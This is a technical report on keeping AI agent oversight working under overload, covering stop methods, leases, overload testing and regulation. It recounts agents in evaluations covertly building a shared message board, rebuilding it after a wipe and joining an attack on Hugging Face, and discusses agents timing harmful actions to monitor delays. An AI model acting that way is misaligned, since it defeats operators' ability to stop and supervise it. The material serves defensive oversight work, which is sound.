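Even a confirmation that a task has stopped can be wrong. Li and colleagues started background tasks in three coding agents and tried to stop them, five times in each agent. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. The operating system had reassigned the process to the machine's first process, so it no longer belonged to Claude Code. Codex stopped its task correctly by sending an interrupt to the task's terminal session. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, could list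 background tasks but had no tool to stop them.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to task numbers that identify a wrapper around the process rather than the process itself. The false report may be worse for an operator than an error, because it leaves the operator no reason to try anything else. It also hides load on the machine, since a process missing from the agent's list can still use memory that a monitor needs.

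The operator should therefore use the operating system to confirm that an agent has stopped. On Linux, the kernel reports whether the agent's control group still contains live processes. Until the operator sees that the group is empty, they should assume the agent is still running, especially if the machine has stopped responding.

### Stopping an agent from outside

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop that escalate from throttling and pausing to isolation and then termination. The table orders the main ways to stop an agent by how much they depend on the overloaded machine.

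| Method | Needs from the machine | Can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the power through a management processor | Nothing | Agents and jobs on other machines |
| Cut the network at a switch | Nothing | All local programs, and jobs already started elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials at the service that issued them | Nothing | All local programs, and sessions that are already open |
| Kill the agent's control group | A working kernel and one small program | Anything the agent started outside the group |
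| Freeze the control group | The same | The same, and the frozen processes keep their memory and locks |
| Cancel through the framework | A responsive agent program | Threads and detached processes |
| Send the agent a message | A model call and the agent's cooperation | Everything, until the agent complies |

#### Freezing and killing

Freezing a control group suspends all its processes and keeps their memory intact, so the agent can resume if the alarm was false. But the machine stays short of memory, and a monitor may have to wait for a lock that a frozen process holds. Killing the group frees the memory and most locks, but destroys unsaved work. According to Linux kernel documentation, killing the group also kills processes that start while the operation is under way. A process waiting for a disk that doesn't respond may survive until the wait ends.

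Both methods work only within the group. They don't stop a container the agent launched through a separate service, a job it scheduled for midnight or a server it rented.

#### Revoking credentials

Revoking a credential stops the agent from using an outside service, wherever the agent is running, but not from deleting local files. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because some services check a credential only at the start of a session and others accept a temporary one until it expires. The issuing service must also be reachable, which may require emergency access to its control plane.

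Zhan and colleagues avoid some of these delays by never giving agents the credentials for outside devices. A program on each machine holds the credentials and checks every device command just before carrying it out, so a stop order applies to the next command after it reaches this program.

#### Cutting the network or the power

Cutting the network at a switch works even if the machine no longer responds. The operator should cut the machine's whole network connection, because a firewall that checks only new connections leaves existing ones open. The cut also isolates any monitor on the machine and stops it from sending logs, unless the monitor uses a separate management network.

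An operator can turn a server off through its management processor, which works independently of the main processors. This stops everything on the server, including other agents and any local monitor. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that cutting the power may corrupt logs. Some servers also restart when power returns, so the operator has to keep the agents from restarting automatically. Cloud customers usually can't reach the management processor and have to stop the machine through the provider's control plane.

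#### Combining the methods

Switching off the power requires the least from the machine but does the most damage to other work, so it should usually come last. For example, an operator could freeze the group and revoke the agent's credentials at the same time, since one may work if the other fails. If the kernel hasn't confirmed the freeze after five seconds, the operator cuts the network. If it still hasn't after another 15 seconds, the operator switches off the power. An agent that could do serious harm within those 20 seconds needs a faster sequence. Software should run the sequence, because people may be too slow during an overload.

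*The Law of Stop* points out that stopping an agent effectively may require action in several places at once, each controlled by a different company. None of these actions undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere.

A stop can also fail because new agents take over. Zhan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to work in isolation, turned a shared software repository into a message board. The experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An operator who stops agents for misbehaving should therefore also stop whatever launches new ones and close the channels the agents share.

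### Leases

All the methods so far work only if an order reaches its destination. With a *lease*, the agent's authority to act expires unless a controller renews it. If the controller crashes or the network fails, no renewal arrives and the agent has to stop.

Suppose a lease lasts 30 seconds, and a small program on the agent's machine requests a renewal every ten.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The program requests a renewal and the controller grants it. The lease now lasts until second 30. |
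| 1 s | The connection to the controller fails. |
| 2 s | The operator orders a stop, but the order can't get through. |
| 10 s | The next renewal request fails, and the program keeps trying. |
| 30 s | The lease expires, and the program freezes the agent's control group. |

The agent stops 28 seconds after the order. In the worst case, the operator gives the order just after a renewal, and the agent keeps running for the full 30 seconds. In that time, an agent that runs a command every five seconds could run six more, and the ledger agent that spent at least $830 a minute would have spent about $415.

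The program has to count the 30 seconds from when it sent its request. If it counted from the reply, and overload delayed the reply by eight seconds, the agent could act until 38 seconds after the request. The program also needs a timer that only counts forward, because a machine's ordinary clock can jump when someone corrects it.

An external gate or the service that receives the payment should check the agent's lease and refuse anything that arrives after it has expired. If the agent's own software did the checking, it might check at second 29, wait ten seconds for a processor, and then send a payment at second 39, after the lease had expired. Actions that the service accepted before the lease expired may still finish.

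Subagents need to be under the same lease as the agent that started them, or they could keep running after that agent stops. In Zhan and colleagues' system, a lease covers an agent and everything below it, and a program on each machine ends tasks that exceed their lease.

#### The cost of false stops

When an agent's lease expires, the agent stops, whether a stop order was lost or the network fault was harmless. With a 30-second lease, an outage of less than about 20 seconds stops no agents if the program retries every second or so. An outage of more than 30 seconds stops them all. For outages between these lengths, whether an agent stops depends on when it last renewed its lease.

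Suppose the controller fails for a minute while 1,000 agents are working. If expiry kills the agents and each loses ten minutes of work, the outage wastes 167 agent-hours. If expiry only freezes them, each loses 30 to 40 seconds, or about ten agent-hours in total. At an illustrative price of $6 per agent-hour, killing them costs about $1,000 and freezing them about $58. Some frozen agents will lose more, because their connections time out or other programs need their locks. Even so, freezing agents first and killing them a few minutes later makes false stops much cheaper.

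Shorter leases limit the harm from a lost order but cause more false stops and more traffic. The table assumes 1,000 agents that each request a renewal after a third of the lease has passed.

| Lease | Longest time an agent can act after a lost order | Shortest outage that can stop agents | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 6 s | About 4 s | 500 |
| 30 s | 30 s | About 20 s | 100 |
| 5 min | 5 min | About 200 s | 10 |

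A six-second lease would be risky in a system like Airlock. If a renewal took 2.3 seconds, as the slowest stop orders did, it would take up more than half of the four-second margin. For most agents, a 30-second lease is a reasonable starting point, with a shorter lease for permissions such as sending payments. An agent could then lose access to payments during a brief outage but continue its other work.

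Renewals also need reserved capacity at the controller and on the network. Otherwise, one agent's burst of requests could delay all renewals and stop every agent on the system. Stopping them would reduce the load, but it would also mean that any faulty agent could shut down the others.

The program that enforces the lease can itself hang or run out of processor time. A *hardware watchdog timer* guards against this by restarting the machine if the program doesn't reset the timer every few seconds. Like the resets on Mars Pathfinder, a restart doesn't remove the cause of the problem, so the agents should stay off until the controller grants them a new lease.

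## Testing the guarantee and the rules that ask for it

A monitor can run late even if the operator has set up every reservation correctly, for instance because of one forgotten lock. The best way to find such a problem is to overload the system on purpose and measure how the oversight processes perform.

### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | Example of a target under overload |
|---|---|---|
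| Share of actions checked | Actions that got a verdict in time, divided by all actions that took effect | 100% of irreversible actions, 99% of others |
| 99th-percentile monitor delay | The time within which 99% of actions get a verdict | 30 seconds |
| Stop latency | The time from the decision to stop an agent until no further effect of it can occur | 5 seconds |
| Log loss | Actions that took effect but are missing from the log, divided by all that took effect | None |

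For a blocking monitor, "in time" means before the action takes effect. For an after-the-fact monitor, the operator has to choose a deadline.

The count of actions should come from somewhere other than the monitor, such as a test service that receives the agents' actions and records when each one arrives. If the monitor crashes for a minute, its own records will omit any actions the agents took in that minute, so those actions won't be counted as unchecked. The test service's records also give a better measure of stop latency than the agent's own report that it has stopped.

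Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. A monitor that refuses half its checks may answer the rest very quickly, and one that holds every action forever never lets an unchecked action through. The operator should therefore also record how much work the agents finish. For the log, the longest gap matters as well as the total loss, because even a loss of 0.01% of a day's records could be concentrated in the same nine seconds.

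Test tools can easily underestimate a monitor's delay if they wait for each verdict before sending the next check. Suppose a tool is set to send one check a second for 1,000 seconds, and the monitor freezes for 100 of those seconds. If the tool waits, it records about 900 checks, only one of them slow, and the 99th percentile delay looks normal. If it keeps sending on schedule, 100 checks arrive during the freeze, and the 99th percentile delay is about 90 seconds. The second figure is right for an after-the-fact monitor, because agents don't wait for its verdicts.

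A few successful stops also prove little. After 20 successes in 20 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that at least 99% of stops succeed, at the same confidence level, takes 299 successes in a row. Both figures assume independent tests, so 299 stop orders during a single burst are weaker evidence than 299 spread over many bursts.

### An overload test, step by step

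The test needs a full-size copy of the system, with scripts in place of most agents. The scripts should run with the agents' permissions and credentials, because an administrator's requests may be exempt from the limits the operator wants to test.

1. Record the measures without any extra load.
2. Every ten seconds, send an action that the monitor should flag, and every minute, order one of the scripts to stop. Continue until the end of the test. The planted actions expose a monitor that returns quick verdicts without examining anything.
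3. Exhaust one resource. Raise the load until the agents' work fails, and then raise it further.
4. Return to normal load and see whether the monitor recovers without help.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other resources.
6. Exhaust several resources at once.

| Resource | How to exhaust it | A mistake this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Run as many busy processes as the limits allow | Each agent has a cap, but the whole group has none |
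| Memory | Start processes that each claim 3 GB within a second | The monitor didn't claim its memory in advance |
| Disk space | Print output until the disk is full | The audit log is on the agents' partition |
| Model server | Send many 40,000-token prompts | Checks wait while the server reads them |
| Account quota | Use a minute's tokens in ten seconds | The monitor shares the agents' quota |
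| Control plane | Repeatedly list every container | Stop orders wait behind the agents' requests |
| Locks | Hold the lock on the session records for a minute | A stop order needs that lock |

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on overloads that spread from one server to the next, recommends testing a system with both gradual and sudden increases in load. A system may pass the gradual test but fail the sudden one, because a gradual increase gives caches time to fill.

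Recovery needs its own test because an overloaded monitor may not recover when its load returns to normal. In Google's example, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at any moment, the load has to drop to about 1,000 before the service can recover. If a monitor failed this way, the agents would have to slow down to about a tenth of their usual rate before it could recover.

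Seven resources give 120 combinations of two or more, and few operators will test them all. The most useful combinations to test are those that a single event could load together. For example, an update that makes every test run print long errors would load the disk, the log and the monitor's model server at once.

### Why ordinary tests miss these failures

Most tests run on a small copy of the system, where a load that grows with the square of the number of agents is easy to overlook. Suppose a monitor's requests take up 1% of an API server's capacity with 100 agents, 4% with 200 and 16% with 400. At that rate of growth, they would take up 100% with 1,000 agents, though a linear projection from the last figure alone would give only 40%. Measuring at several sizes reveals such growth early. It can't replace a test at full scale, since some problems appear only above a certain size, as OpenAI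 learned from the telemetry service that had worked well in its test cluster.

A monitor tested on shared machines during a quiet weekend may pass only because it used spare capacity that was not reserved for it. Google warns that idle processor time on shared machines can disappear as soon as another team starts a large job. During the test, the operator should therefore cap the monitor at exactly the amount it has reserved.

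Tests should include dependencies that hang as well as ones that return errors, because some shared dependencies are revealed only when they hang. For example, a monitor that sends statistics to a dashboard can carry on at once if the dashboard returns an error, but may wait if the dashboard never answers. In a similar example from Google, a service can handle 1,000 requests at a time and receives 1,000 a second, each of which normally takes a tenth of a second. If 5% of them hang until a 100-second deadline, those alone would need capacity for 5,000 at a time, and about 80% of all requests fail.

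Caches can also delay a failure, as they did in OpenAI's outage, so a short test may end before anything goes wrong.

Components fail at different loads, so each needs its own test, but separate tests don't show how components affect one another. For example, if three layers of software each try a failed request four times, one action can cause 64 attempts on the database beneath them.

Many tests stop at the highest load anyone expects. Mars Pathfinder's tests stopped there, and the data rates on Mars were higher than expected. Testing until the system fails shows how far the load can exceed the forecast.

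### Agents that could gain from a slow monitor

Suppose a monitor falls behind 1% of the time. If harmful actions are unrelated to load, about 1% of them happen while it is behind. If an agent can cause the delay, or notice it and wait for it, nearly all of that agent's harmful actions could happen during the delay. The monitor's average delay may be the same in both cases, so the operator should judge the monitor by its worst test result.

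Agents can create load in endless ways, but enforced limits make it feasible to find the worst case. In the earlier example, limits on each agent's unread tokens gave a calculated maximum delay of 20 seconds for the monitor's replicas. A test that fills every agent's allowance at once should never show a longer delay. If it shows 35 seconds, the calculation has left something out, perhaps a shared server that slows the replicas down.

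Scripts that push every limit at once still test only the limits the operator knows about. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. The guidance recommends designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. It also recommends that both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before anyone relies on them, but that AI systems do so only where straying outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. An AI system that searches for ways to slow a monitor should therefore work on an isolated copy.

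### Fault injection

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest behaves as planned. Google suggests doing this in a small part of the live service, for example by reducing the number of servers, removing a cluster's capacity all at once, or making a supporting service stop responding. Real traffic can reveal limits that artificial load does not, but Google advises having extra capacity ready in case the automatic protections fail. After its 2024 outage, OpenAI promised regular exercises in which engineers rapidly replace an entire cluster.

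To test oversight, an operator could kill half of the monitor's replicas, delay every verdict by a minute, or cut the connection to the controller that renews the agents' leases. The operator should write down beforehand what ought to happen, such as agents holding payments but continuing to read files, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever the system does.

Breaking a monitor during a test leaves live agents with less supervision. The first tests should therefore involve only a few agents whose actions the operator can undo, and a second monitor or a person should watch those agents.

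An operator could test the guarantee continuously by keeping one agent in fifty close to its limits, so that backpressure and the switch to simpler checks get daily use. Google similarly recommends regularly running a small group of servers near overload, because unused code often turns out not to work.

Li and colleagues ran experiments on failing monitors, Zhan and colleagues on stop orders, and Khan on a busy gate. Each covers part of such a programme. Combining their methods in one test would show whether a system that stops some agents quickly under load also keeps checking the rest.

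### What the rules require

Neither NIST's two main controls on overload nor the EU AI Act's articles on oversight and robustness explicitly require oversight to keep working when a system is overloaded.

The two controls are part of SP 800-53, the catalogue that also contains NIST's rules on audit logs. SC-5 covers denial of service, in which a system becomes unavailable to those who need it. According to Open Security Architecture's summary of the current revision, an organisation specifies which types of event to cover, whether to protect against them or limit their effects, and which controls to use. The organisation could include overloads caused by its own agents, but SC-5 doesn't require it to.

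SC-6, on resource availability, comes closer to requiring this guarantee. According to CSF Tools' *SC-6*, organisations must name resources and allocate them by priority, quota or other controls they choose. Each organisation also decides which processes rank highest, so it could rank its monitors last and still comply. SC-6 is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, the standard sets of controls from which organisations start, so it applies only where somebody has chosen to add it.

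NIST could change this for agents with an *overlay*, a set of controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. As of October 2026, the only draft it listed was an outline for predictive AI. The agent overlays would be a good place to require SC-6, with monitors and stop orders given the highest priority.

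The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends building ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate agents' activity, testing controls before use, and running drills. It doesn't specify how heavily loaded the system should be when the controls are tested. It also calls for independent auditors, who could run an overload test themselves instead of relying on the operator's results.

Such tests matter more where most of the monitors are AI models, because a shortage of model capacity could disable nearly all oversight at once. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the president of the evaluator METR told Congress that using AI models for most monitoring had become normal in the test environments of leading AI companies, because people can't sift through so much data. According to Johnson, the guidance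 warns against relying solely on AI monitors.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its Articles 14 and 15 cover only high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists high-risk uses such as employment decisions, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The two articles probably don't cover an agent that only writes ordinary software.

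The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to monitor it for anomalies and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't mention load or reserved resources, but a regulator could reasonably argue that it covers overload, because an overloaded system is still in use and a stop button that takes ten minutes to work isn't effective.

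Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the customer to carry out. A company that sells agent software can't reserve computing resources on its customers' machines, but it can tell them how much capacity its monitor needs.

Article 15, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is one permitted way to achieve this. An agent's flooding of its own monitor could count as such a fault. The article's cybersecurity requirement fits that case less well, because it concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties, and the agent belongs to the operator.

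Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. Cooley gives 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

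The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. Those standards could specify the load under which a stop button must work. But they may not apply to many systems for years, because a model on the market before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.
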